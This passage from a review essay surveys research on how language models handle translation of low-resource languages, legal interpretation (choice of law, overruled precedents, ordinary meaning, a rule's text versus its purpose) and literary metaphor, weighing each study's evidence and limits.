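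Archaeologists meet the same problem with pottery. Bellat and colleagues describe a method that Hörr and others developed to make building typologies less subjective. It starts with clustering, then combines clustering with labelled examples, and ends with ordinary classification. The computer can make the first grouping more repeatable, but someone still has to decide which groups count as types. After that, the types look like a fixed list of categories, which the next model can learn through ordinary pattern recognition.

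### Translation outside familiar languages and subjects

A reader who knows only the target language often can't spot a wrong translation, because it can be perfectly fluent.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained German–English systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. Given a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you", the system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software texts produced "Switches to paused". LLMs are trained on so many kinds of text that they would have no trouble with this sentence. The errors are still instructive because each system produced text in the style of its training data, with no warning to the reader.

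Languages with little written material are harder for models to translate. Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on three of them in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). They scored translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference version. Without help, Gemini scored 65.2 from Nepali into English, 41.3 from Guarani, which is spoken in Paraguay, and 12.7 from Kalamang, which it had almost certainly never seen. Newer LLMs may score higher, and the Kalamang test used different sentences, so the exact gaps mean little. The order is what one would expect if translation quality depends on how much of a language the model has seen.

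### One grammar book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an LLM could learn Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia, from reference material in its prompt. On chrF, a translation measure that ignores word order, the best LLM scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. The LLMs translated with some success, but these scores don't establish that they had learned the grammar.

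Aycock and colleagues doubted this because the earlier experiment had not separated the grammar book's explanations of the rules from its many example sentences with translations. They also criticised the experiment's small test sets, of 50 short sentences in each direction, and noted that the person might have kept learning from the test itself. They gave Gemini the book's explanations and examples separately.

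| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English, with less than a fifth of its text. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, apparently because it contained more of the test's words, not because its explanations helped. Aycock and colleagues found that a prompt's score closely followed the share of those words it contained. A word list with no grammar beat the explanations in both directions. For Guarani, Gemini translated worse with the whole book than with no help.

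A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. This also suggests that the useful information was in the sentence pairs.

Gemini could use some grammar when a task required it. Aycock and colleagues asked it to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words in the wrong order, and to label the grammatical parts of words. It did best on these tasks when given the examples and a compact list of the language's features, such as its usual word order. It had trouble using explanations of grammar to translate.

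The finding has limits. Nobody on the team spoke Kalamang, so the scores rest on overlap with reference translations. The explanations were written for linguists, so they make a poor textbook. Both LLMs also came out before models that reason at length became common, and a model that works through a rule step by step might get more out of it. Still, the study supports the common claim quite well for the LLMs of 2024. They could translate a language they had never seen when the prompt supplied matching sentences, but did much worse when they had to apply rules themselves.

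### Idioms and lost scripts

Translating some sentences takes more than matching them to examples. A Danish letter may say that "there is no cow on the ice", which means that there is nothing to worry about. A literal translation would lose that meaning. Danes use the phrase often, so an LLM's training data probably included an explanation of it, and no new interpretation is needed. A family's private phrase, such as the green door in the merchants' letters, has no such record, so a translator has to work out what it meant before choosing the English words.

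An undeciphered script is the extreme case of unfamiliar material. Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, was one until 1952, when Michael Ventris showed that its language was Greek. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) describes a program that was given Linear B words and Greek words and matched 67.3% of the related words correctly. That is impressive, but the researchers had told the program which language to compare with Linear B. Ventris did not know this when he began, and he first thought the language might be related to Etruscan.

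Even the signs of an unknown script may be uncertain, since two marks may be different signs or the same sign in two people's handwriting. *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts relying on combinatorial optimisation* points to variation between scribes as an important influence on how scholars interpret a writing system. Telling such marks apart is ordinary pattern recognition when the alphabet is known, but with an unknown script the decipherer also has to discover the list of categories.

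Linear A, an older script from Crete, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess roughly how its words sounded. They can't translate it because they haven't identified the language, but they have worked out a few words. On some accounting tablets, a word transcribed as *ku-ro* stands before a number that equals the sum of the entries above it, so it almost certainly means "total". Scholars inferred this without a parallel text or a related language, by considering what an accountant would be likely to write at the end of a list and checking the arithmetic.

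### Where the division holds

| Task | What is fixed in advance | How an error shows | Unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | The categories or the scale | By comparison with a known answer | The model still gives an answer of the usual kind; accuracy falls where learned formulas no longer help |
| Clustering | A measure of distance and a rule for forming groups | Only when the groups fail some purpose | Groups still appear, with nothing to mark them wrong |
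| Translation | The source text, but not the wording | To a bilingual reader, or against a reference | Fluent errors; quality depends heavily on matching examples |
| Interpretation | The text and the question | By argument, and occasionally by new evidence | Existing readings may not apply, and there is often no agreed answer to score against |

Pattern recognition and translation differ most clearly from interpretation when someone can check an answer without having to argue for it, as with recovering a hidden word in a deed or translating an ordinary Nepali sentence. Clustering is closer to interpretation because it has no single correct answer, and choosing a distance measure and naming the groups already involve judgement about what matters.

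Unfamiliar material and contested interpretation are separate difficulties. Unfamiliar material reduced accuracy in restoration and translation, which do not usually require a contested reading. Historians still disagree about the *Res Gestae*, even though it is one of the most studied Latin inscriptions.

Pattern recognition also depends on earlier interpretation more than is apparent from its scores. Aeneas's dates count as accurate when they are close to the dates historians assigned, often after long argument. If historians redated a group of inscriptions, that would be a concept shift for Aeneas.

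## Studies of language models in legal interpretation

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can argue about a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule's settled meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck fits any dictionary definition of a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe gives little reason to exclude it. Fuller concluded that readers can't tell which cases are plain without asking what the rule is for.

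Existing examples settle the core, so applying a rule there is close to pattern recognition. Cases at the edge call for a novel interpretation.

Researchers have tested language models on several legal tasks that are easy to confuse. Predicting a decision means guessing what a court will do, which can be done well without giving reasons. Finding the applicable law means working out which rules govern the case. Justifying a reading means arguing that a rule, properly understood, does or doesn't cover the facts. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) consider selecting the rule and applying it to the facts the two most demanding stages of a judge's work. They ran no tests, but they explain that this work is unusual because a judge may not decline to decide when the law is unclear, and every step must be open to scrutiny by the parties, appeal courts and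 the public.

### Predicting decisions in Strasbourg

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained simple classifiers on the words of the court's published cases. For each of nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, the classifier predicted whether the court had found a violation. Average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%.

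Only testing on later cases resembles real forecasting. With a random split, a model can learn from a 2015 case and then "predict" one from 2012, and similar complaints from the same years can appear in both the training and test sets. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the texts came from finished judgments, whose account of the facts may already favour the outcome.

Medvedeva and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the judges' surnames, and it was right 65% of the time. This shortcut would stop working as judges retired, but it shows how accurate prediction can be without any interpretation of the Convention. These were small statistical models, so the scores do not show what an LLM of 2026 could do, but the warning about random splits applies to any model.

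### Cases under an older law

The law that governs a case is usually the version in force when the relevant events happened. China's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, replaced several older statutes and changed some of their rules. Suppose a woman without a husband, children or living parents died in 2019. One brother survived her, and another had died earlier, leaving a daughter. Under the old succession law, the surviving brother would inherit everything. Under the Civil Code, the niece would take her father's share. A court that hears the dispute in 2023 should still apply the old law.

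Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half applied the Civil Code and half an older statute. They gave LLMs the facts and the claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. A model's score was the number of provisions it got right, in the right version, divided by the total number of different provisions named by the model, the court or both. If the court cited three and the model named two of those and one other, it would score two out of four, or 50%.

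All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the newer law and below 25% on cases under the older law. Huang and colleagues later added more recent models, including the last two in the table.

| Model and reasoning setting | Newer law | Older law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 84.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 82.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 70.1% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 71.7% | 32.3% |
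| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 68.2% | 41.0% |

A model that always applied the Civil Code would score zero on the older cases, and Opus 4.6 came close to that. Across the nine original models, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The opposite mistake made up at most 14%.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models were familiar with the older law by showing them 50 provisions that the reform had changed substantially and asking whether each came from the Civil Code or its predecessor. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time. On 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition, such as a dispute over events before 2021, every model scored above 80%. The models could evidently recognise the old statutes and apply the rule for choosing between versions, so simple unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their errors. They mostly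 erred by not checking the dates in real cases, where they had not been told that the dates mattered.

A new code is a concept shift, and the usual danger is that a model trained before the change keeps giving the old answer. These models, however, had probably been trained on plenty of text about both laws, and they gave the new answer too often. One plausible reason is that most people who ask about the law want to know the current law, though the study did not establish the cause.

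### What a reminder changes

Huang and colleagues then reminded the model, in its instructions, to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, but did not tell it which version to choose. A longer hint also summarised the rules on retroactivity and their exceptions. The table gives scores on older-law cases.

| Model | No hint | Reminder | Reminder and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
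| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 2.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 8.2% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 9.2% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 1.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 29.2% | 26.4% | 16.4% |

The reminder worked well for most models that reasoned before answering. Without it, longer reasoning rarely helped, and the highest score among the original models came from a small one that did not reason. Scores on general reasoning tests also predicted success on the older cases poorly (correlations of 0.15 to 0.19). With the longer hint, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76, though they are based on only 10 to 13 model settings. This supports the view that the models had abilities they were not using.

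Huang and colleagues looked for a sign of this in four models they could run themselves. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over possible next words at the points in its written reasoning that concerned versions of the law. The spread widened with the hints, which may mean that the models were treating the choice of law as less settled, but it does not prove that they weighed the alternatives.

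However, Huang and colleagues compared the hints only on cases where the older law was right. A reminder about retroactivity suggests that an older law may apply, and on these cases any push towards older law raises the score. The reminder would be much less useful if it also made models apply repealed statutes to recent disputes. Finding out would require running both halves of the data with the hints. Users also have to realise that the version of the law is at issue before they can give such a hint, and people without legal training often won't.

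### Overruled precedents

Language models have trouble with older American cases too, for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Half the decisions were longer than 17,600 words. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case.

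| Date of the overruling decision | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72.3% | 53.8% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 74.7% | 82.5% |

The earliest figures are 11 and 6 right answers out of 17, so Gemini's ten-point drop could easily be chance. GPT-5's decline is more convincing because it already appears in the middle period, which has 65 pairs. Three weaker models also did worse on the earliest cases than on the latest, but two of them hardly ever got an answer right in any period.

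Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic terms, older citation styles and a different way of building an argument. That would make it an ordinary out-of-distribution failure on unfamiliar text. Another explanation is that the models had partly memorised the answers for modern cases. Law schools and newspapers discuss the famous overrulings of recent decades at length, and a model trained on those discussions can rely less on the text of the opinion. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the case names throughout each opinion would help to do so, because a model that answered with a memorised name would then be wrong.

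Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, Gemini's accuracy fell to 42.4%, and it answered "unknown" 131 times. It had done much better when it had to find the overruled case itself. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown" but wrongly denied 55 of the 236 overrulings. Both models were always right when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but they needed only the dates to answer that.

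This is reading and retrieval more than interpretation, because the Court had said explicitly that it was overruling the case. A lawyer has to get this step right before arguing about what the precedents still in force mean.

### Asking for the ordinary meaning

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a disputed word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court wrote in a separate opinion that he had asked LLMs about the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that they were trained on so much everyday English that they could usefully predict how people use words.

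Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that reasoning on 138 invented claims based on real insurance policies. Each claim depended on the meaning of a phrase, for example whether a satnav is a car "accessory". They asked fifteen models whether the policyholder was covered, wording the question in nine ways. One wording was a plain yes-or-no question. Others reversed the options, asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

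Models gave the same verdict in all nine wordings for only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. The share of claims that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama judged covered shifted by about 45 percentage points when the question changed from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered". Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 claims when asked the plain question. A party who wanted a particular verdict could keep rewording the question until a model gave it.

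The headline figure understates the consistency of GPT-4, the strongest model. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five claims, but it gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 claims. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which people also find confusing. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, however, the models overall were unanimous on only a third of the combinations.

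Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with an earlier human survey that had about 30 answers per claim. GPT-4 on the plain question matched the survey most closely. The difference between its probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who said "covered". With a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, this difference predicted the majority view 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

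One of GPT-4's worst misses shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong. An artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water" from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. However, the researchers had added an instruction for the models to consider how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub fits that phrase well enough, and the more obvious objection to coverage is that paint isn't water. The model and the people may therefore have been answering slightly different questions.

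### A rule's words and its purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its experiments separate a rule's text from its purpose, which conflict in Fuller's truck example. If a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, a customer with an unruly dog breaks both the text and the purpose, while a blind customer with a calm guide dog breaks only the text. A customer with a badly behaved monkey breaks only the purpose, and one who simply comes to dinner breaks neither.

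Nunes and colleagues used four rules of this kind, including "no vehicles in the park". They took 16 published cases and wrote 16 matching ones that were not online when the models' training ended. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (Llama 3.2, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in a case had broken the rule. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model.

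Although Nunes and colleagues had designed the new cases to match the old ones exactly, people gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases. Breaking the text raised a person's rating by 2.78 points in the new cases and 3.08 in the old. All four models also gave the text less weight in the new cases. A model that merely repeated published answers could not have done this, since nobody had published any for the new cases.

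The new cases still closely resembled the old ones. A service dog replaced the guide dog, and a parrot replaced the monkey. The park rule is also among the most discussed examples in legal philosophy, and any large collection of English text probably contains many arguments about it. The result is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but weaker evidence about how a model would handle a dispute with a new structure as well as new details.

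A second experiment used newer, smaller models, four versions of the general instructions and a reversed rating scale. The effects of text and purpose persisted under every change. Correlations between the models' average ratings and human averages were at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91.

Two more experiments drew on the finding that people give the text more weight when they must wait 15 seconds before answering than when they must answer within four seconds. Telling an LLM about a time limit does not change how long it has, so one might expect a model that understood the task to ignore the limit. GPT-4o and Llama ignored it, but Claude 3 and Gemini Pro changed some answers. All four newer models also changed some answers, and two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human pattern. Nunes and colleagues accept that this raises a worry about memorisation, but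 the pattern was fragile and varied with the instructions.

The last experiment varied how much five reasoning models actually deliberated. This made no detectable difference for most, including GPT-5.5, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to the text when it reasoned more.

### Why the two sets of results differ

| | Purushothama and colleagues | Nunes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 open-weight models, many small or without much training after the first stage, and GPT-4 | 13 models trained to follow instructions, from 2024 to 2026 |
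| Cases | 138 insurance claims | Four rules, with 16 old and 16 new cases |
| Changes to the prompt | The question itself, including negations | General instructions, rating scale, mention of a time limit |
| Human baseline | About 30 answers per claim | 115 people rating 16 cases each |
| Main measure | Whether each verdict stays the same | Whether text and purpose affect ratings on average |

The instability is partly explained by the choice of models. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training after pretraining, because Newsom's argument rested on the amount of text used in pretraining. They report that Petersen and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on similar material. With reasoning switched on, its answers were fairly stable across wordings, but their agreement with people's answers was still lacking. Newer models may therefore be becoming more stable without becoming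 reliable guides to what ordinary people think.

A high correlation between model and human ratings over a mixture of core and edge cases is weak evidence that they agree on the edge cases. In half of the cases in the rule experiments, text and purpose point the same way, and these easy cases can produce a high correlation by themselves. In an invented example, people give average ratings of 6.8 when both the text and the purpose of a rule are broken, 1.2 when neither is, 4.5 when only the text is and 3 when only the purpose is. A model gives 6.9 and 1.1 in the easy cases but swaps the other two, with 3 for text and 4.5 for purpose. Its ratings still correlate with the human ones at 0.87, and breaking either the text or the purpose still raises them. The real models did not reverse the disputed cases like this. In the old scenarios, the first four models gave text more weight than purpose,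 as people had in earlier research.

The results are therefore compatible. LLMs respond to the considerations that matter to people applying a rule, and they also do so on newly written examples. But a judge would want a dependable single answer about a single disputed phrase, and this doesn't show that LLMs can give one.

### Disputes from real courts

Some experiments come closer to a judge's work. In one by Martínez, described by Purushothama and colleagues, judges, lawyers, laypeople and LLMs answered questions of ordinary meaning from decided American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez argues that LLMs can match the lay consensus at least as often as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues got a similar figure from different data, but concluded that judges should be wary of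 a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

Both positions are reasonable because they use different standards. Martínez compares the model with the courts, which are also imperfect at this task. The other position concerns whether the model's answer should count as evidence by itself. An 83% success rate might be reason for a judge to reconsider a first impression, but not to decide a case on the model's answer alone.

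Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models a summary of a whole case and asked which party should win. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the same model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. The inconsistency is harder to attribute to wording, because the prompt didn't change. Deciding a case is a broader task than interpreting a phrase, since the outcome may depend on evidence or procedure.

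All these tests score verdicts, and justification has had much less attention. Nunes and colleagues examined a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering. It tended to rely on the text of the rule, even when only the purpose had been broken, and seldom mentioned the purpose, although purpose clearly affected the ratings. The sample is too small to settle much, but if the pattern holds, a model can reach a humanlike verdict and give reasons that leave out part of what produced it. This would hardly matter in a forecaster, but it is a serious defect in a judge, because the losing party can challenge only the reasons given in the judgment.

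### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that even a stable model that usually sides with the majority could cause "ambiguity collapse", in which an LLM settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the ways people normally argue about meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue because it had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that might count. A bare yes or no hides both that the Bible is a borderline case and the reasons on each side.

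Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several possible harms. A person who asks a model what a rule means may never learn that another reading exists, or may stop working through such questions at all. Power over the meaning of public rules may pass from courts, which have to explain their decisions, to companies that train models. If everyone consults the same few models, less common readings may fall out of use. The paper is mainly conceptual and illustrates these harms without measuring how often they occur.

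The experiments offer some support for the basic worry. When Nunes and colleagues asked the same model many times, its ratings of a case varied less than different people's ratings did. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.16 points for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for the four models, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' randomness to bring their variation closer to people's. The gap was statistically clear for only two of the four models. A judge who asked a model the same question twenty times could easily mistake this consistency for agreement among speakers.

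Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning. A judge can learn from a 55 to 45 split that a word has no single ordinary meaning in that setting, but can't learn this from an LLM that just answers yes. In the insurance test, GPT-4's internal probabilities contained some information about how divided people were. But the probability of the next word is not a share of the population, and the judge sees only the model's answer, not its probabilities.

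Defenders of LLMs can reply that the older methods have similar faults. A judge who relies on intuition consults only one English speaker, usually an elderly lawyer. Judges can also search for a dictionary that supports the reading they prefer, much as a party can reword a prompt. Hoffman and Arbel, two legal scholars who favour using LLMs, argue that the method doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives.

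Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that people and institutions also often reduce ambiguous texts to a single reading, but they see three differences when LLMs do it. LLMs are so cheap and convenient that one model's tendencies can affect a great many decisions. People tend to take a polished answer as final but might argue with a colleague's opinion. An institution usually reaches its reading through a known procedure, under somebody's name, with a chance of appeal.

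The point about procedure is weak in a case like *Snell*, where Newsom published his question and reasons under his own name, so lawyers and other judges could criticise them, and did. The point is much stronger when a private query never appears in the judgment, or when a school removes a book. The point about scale holds in both settings. Judges' intuitions are unreliable, but they differ, and disagreement between courts can expose a doubtful reading. If a thousand judges consulted the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

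No one yet knows whether LLMs are easier to misuse than dictionaries. Testing this would require giving lawyers the same disputes, letting some search dictionaries and others reword prompts, and counting how often each group could get the answers their clients wanted.

A judge has to choose one reading of an ambiguous text, but the model need not make that choice. Purushothama and colleagues mention a proposal by Waldon and others for a "dialectical" use of LLMs that does not depend on the model's own judgment. A judge in the trampoline case could, for example, ask an LLM for the best argument on each side of whether the work was landscaping, then check both against the policy.

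## Studies of literary, historical and qualitative interpretation

Scholars can disagree for generations about what a poem means or how Neanderthals lived because, unlike a court ruling on a disputed word, they never have to settle on one reading. Someone testing a model's interpretation therefore has no settled answer to score it against.

### Judging without an answer key

The obvious substitute is agreement with experts. This works well when the experts agree for good reasons, but it penalises an interpretation for being new. In the late nineteenth century, most scholars thought of Neanderthals as brutish. A model that called them skilled toolmakers at the time would have scored badly, although few archaeologists would object to that description now.

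Blind ratings, in which people score interpretations without knowing who wrote them, remove prejudice for or against machines, but the result still depends on who the raters are. Holyoak (2025), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, showed two poetry experts a poem by a person and one by GPT-5, and both preferred the person's poem for its complexity. He contrasts this with an earlier study in which non-experts preferred AI-generated poems for their simplicity. Raters of interpretations may differ in the same way, and a fluent sentence can impress someone who doesn't know the text well.

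A tester can also check whether the source supports an interpretation. *KRISTEVA* (2025) introduced a test of close reading, the detailed study of how a literary text's words work together. It treats interpretations as more or less plausible, depending on whether a careful reader would find the argument persuasive. Checking claims against the text catches inventions, such as made-up quotations. But a text can support two incompatible readings, and it usually supports a dull paraphrase more strongly than a bold reading.

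Finally, an interpretation may be useful to later work. The parallels that Aeneas found between Augustus's inscription and Roman legal documents will be valuable if they lead historians to new evidence or better questions. It can take many years to find out whether they do, and fashion affects which ideas people take up. Some mistaken interpretations have also led to very productive research.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers would like LLMs to score interpretations instead. *Poller* (2026) tested this for poetry. People judged GPT-4's understanding of poems to be over 76% accurate, but when several leading LLMs scored such interpretations, their scores were far from the human ones. A model that can interpret a poem reasonably well may therefore be a poor judge of other interpretations.

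### Metaphors from Serbian poems

*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) reports a March 2023 test of GPT-4 on metaphors the model had probably never seen. Such metaphors are hard to find, because everyday ones like "life is a journey" are certain to be in the training text and the ones psychologists invent for experiments tend to be weak. The researchers took 55 metaphors from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems, put each into the form "X is Y", such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre", and had them translated into English.

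They then looked for signs that the material was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 responded that it could analyse 14 of the 65 original poems, but it could not supply the missing lines of any of them. A web search found 19 of the 55 English phrases online before 2022, sometimes in unrelated texts. "Love is radiance", for example, appeared in a poem by another writer.

GPT-4 and 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote short interpretations of the metaphors. Three other students, who did not know that a model was involved, scored each interpretation from 0 to 2. An interpretation earned 2 points if it applied fitting qualities of one thing to the other, such as a horse's wildness to a waterfall. GPT-4's average score was higher than every student's. Both did better on phrases that were already online, but GPT-4's advantage was no greater for those phrases.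 This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised interpretations.

The size of GPT-4's advantage over the students is less certain. The overall difference only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.045$) and rests on one set of answers from one model.

Ichien and colleagues also reversed the metaphors. People often interpreted "A butterfly is a man" as if it meant that a man is a butterfly. Human participants restored the original order in 50% of cases and GPT-4 in 56%, mostly for the same metaphors (a correlation of 0.79). Nobody had asked for this, so GPT-4 was doing more than rewording the phrase. It may have inferred the most sensible message, as people do, or the usual order may have been more probable given its training text.

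The comparison group, psychology students earning course credit, sets a fairly low standard. Removing the rest of the poem made the task easier, since the poem might have given a line an unusual meaning that readers had to work out, but also harder, since it might have helped them understand the line. The metaphors were newly worded, but comparing love to light is very old.

### Whole poems

In another part of the study, GPT-4 interpreted eight short English poems. Six were unpublished, and two had appeared after its training data ended. Koon Woon, a poet and publisher who did not know that an AI was involved, graded seven of the interpretations "excellent", the top grade, and the other "good".

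Woon had written three of the eight poems, and Holyoak had written three more. Poets know what they meant, so they are well-informed but not neutral judges of their own poems. The study included no human interpretations for comparison, so the grades can't show whether a good literature student would have done better. After the last poem, Woon said, unprompted, that the interpretations were correct but had no flair and conveyed little of how a reader feels the poem. He suspected that their author was relying on a formula and might be an AI.

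In a 2025 follow-up case study, Holyoak gave a newer model, GPT-5, his poem "The Sifter", which had never been online. GPT-5 interpreted the poem as being about ageing and fading memory, and about a person who changes from a builder into someone who searches through what is left. Holyoak found nothing in its analysis to dispute. The study was not a replication, and it used one poem, with no blind raters of the interpretation and no comparison group.

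Holyoak's account of writing the poem complicates this approval. He noticed only afterwards that the ending was more hopeful than he had intended, so even he did not have the whole interpretation in advance. GPT-5 also found hope in the ending. But the title came from people in protective suits whom he had watched searching the ruins of burned houses after a fire destroyed his own home. GPT-5 treated the poem's ashes and ruins as symbols of mortality and did not mention a real fire. Whether it missed something depends on whether the circumstances of writing are part of a poem's meaning, which critics have long disputed.

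These are among the best results for LLMs on interpretive tasks, and the models could not have memorised the texts. However, the texts were still fairly familiar in kind, since old age, lost time and ashes are common subjects in poetry.

### Shared words and foreign idioms

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) argues that LLMs' apparent skill with metaphor depends heavily on surface wording. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri gave seven openly available LLMs pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant". They then had another LLM rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. If metaphor was the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier.

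They were harder. The table gives the accuracy of the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, on five collections of sentence pairs. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, so a higher figure means less shared wording.

| Collection | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edit distance, metaphorical | Edit distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
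| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

In several of these collections, the designers had replaced a metaphor with a literal phrase, so the sentences in a pair differed by little more than a word. Rewriting made the sentences longer and less alike. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared words and sentence length affected the models more than metaphor did.

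Their explanation is plausible, but the rewriting changed more than the wording. One rewrite changed a fashion designer's "muse" to a model. A model need not be a muse, so the correct answer changed, but the answer key still had the old one, and Qwen was marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Other rewrites still contained metaphors. The pattern across collections is also uneven. Meta4XNLI has the longest sentences and by far the largest edit distance, yet Qwen's accuracy on it was the third highest. A better test would change the amount of shared wording while keeping the metaphor and the meaning the same.

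The study gives good reason to distrust high scores on these tests, but it doesn't explain the Serbian result, because there GPT-4 had to write its own interpretation and had no second sentence to match against the first.

Metaphors from another culture are a more direct test of unfamiliarity. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors* (2025) asked ChatGPT and Llama to explain Danish expressions. Both were much better at explaining expressions that also exist in English than those specific to Danish culture, and they often failed to capture the feeling a Danish expression conveys. This is probably because they relied on similar English phrases with different meanings. It is therefore less safe to assume that an LLM will understand an idiom just because Danes use it often. The evidence is preliminary, since the study used a pilot collection of 150 expressions and divided them by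 culture only tentatively.

### A day in the life of a Neanderthal

Archaeologists study Neanderthals through bones, tools and traces of fire, and their interpretations have changed greatly since the 1860s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) measured how closely AI-generated descriptions matched the published research.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 200 one-paragraph descriptions of a day in a Neanderthal's life, and the image generator DALL-E 3 for 400 pictures. Half the requests mentioned expert knowledge. For comparison, the researchers collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works from 1923 to 2023 that mentioned Neanderthals.

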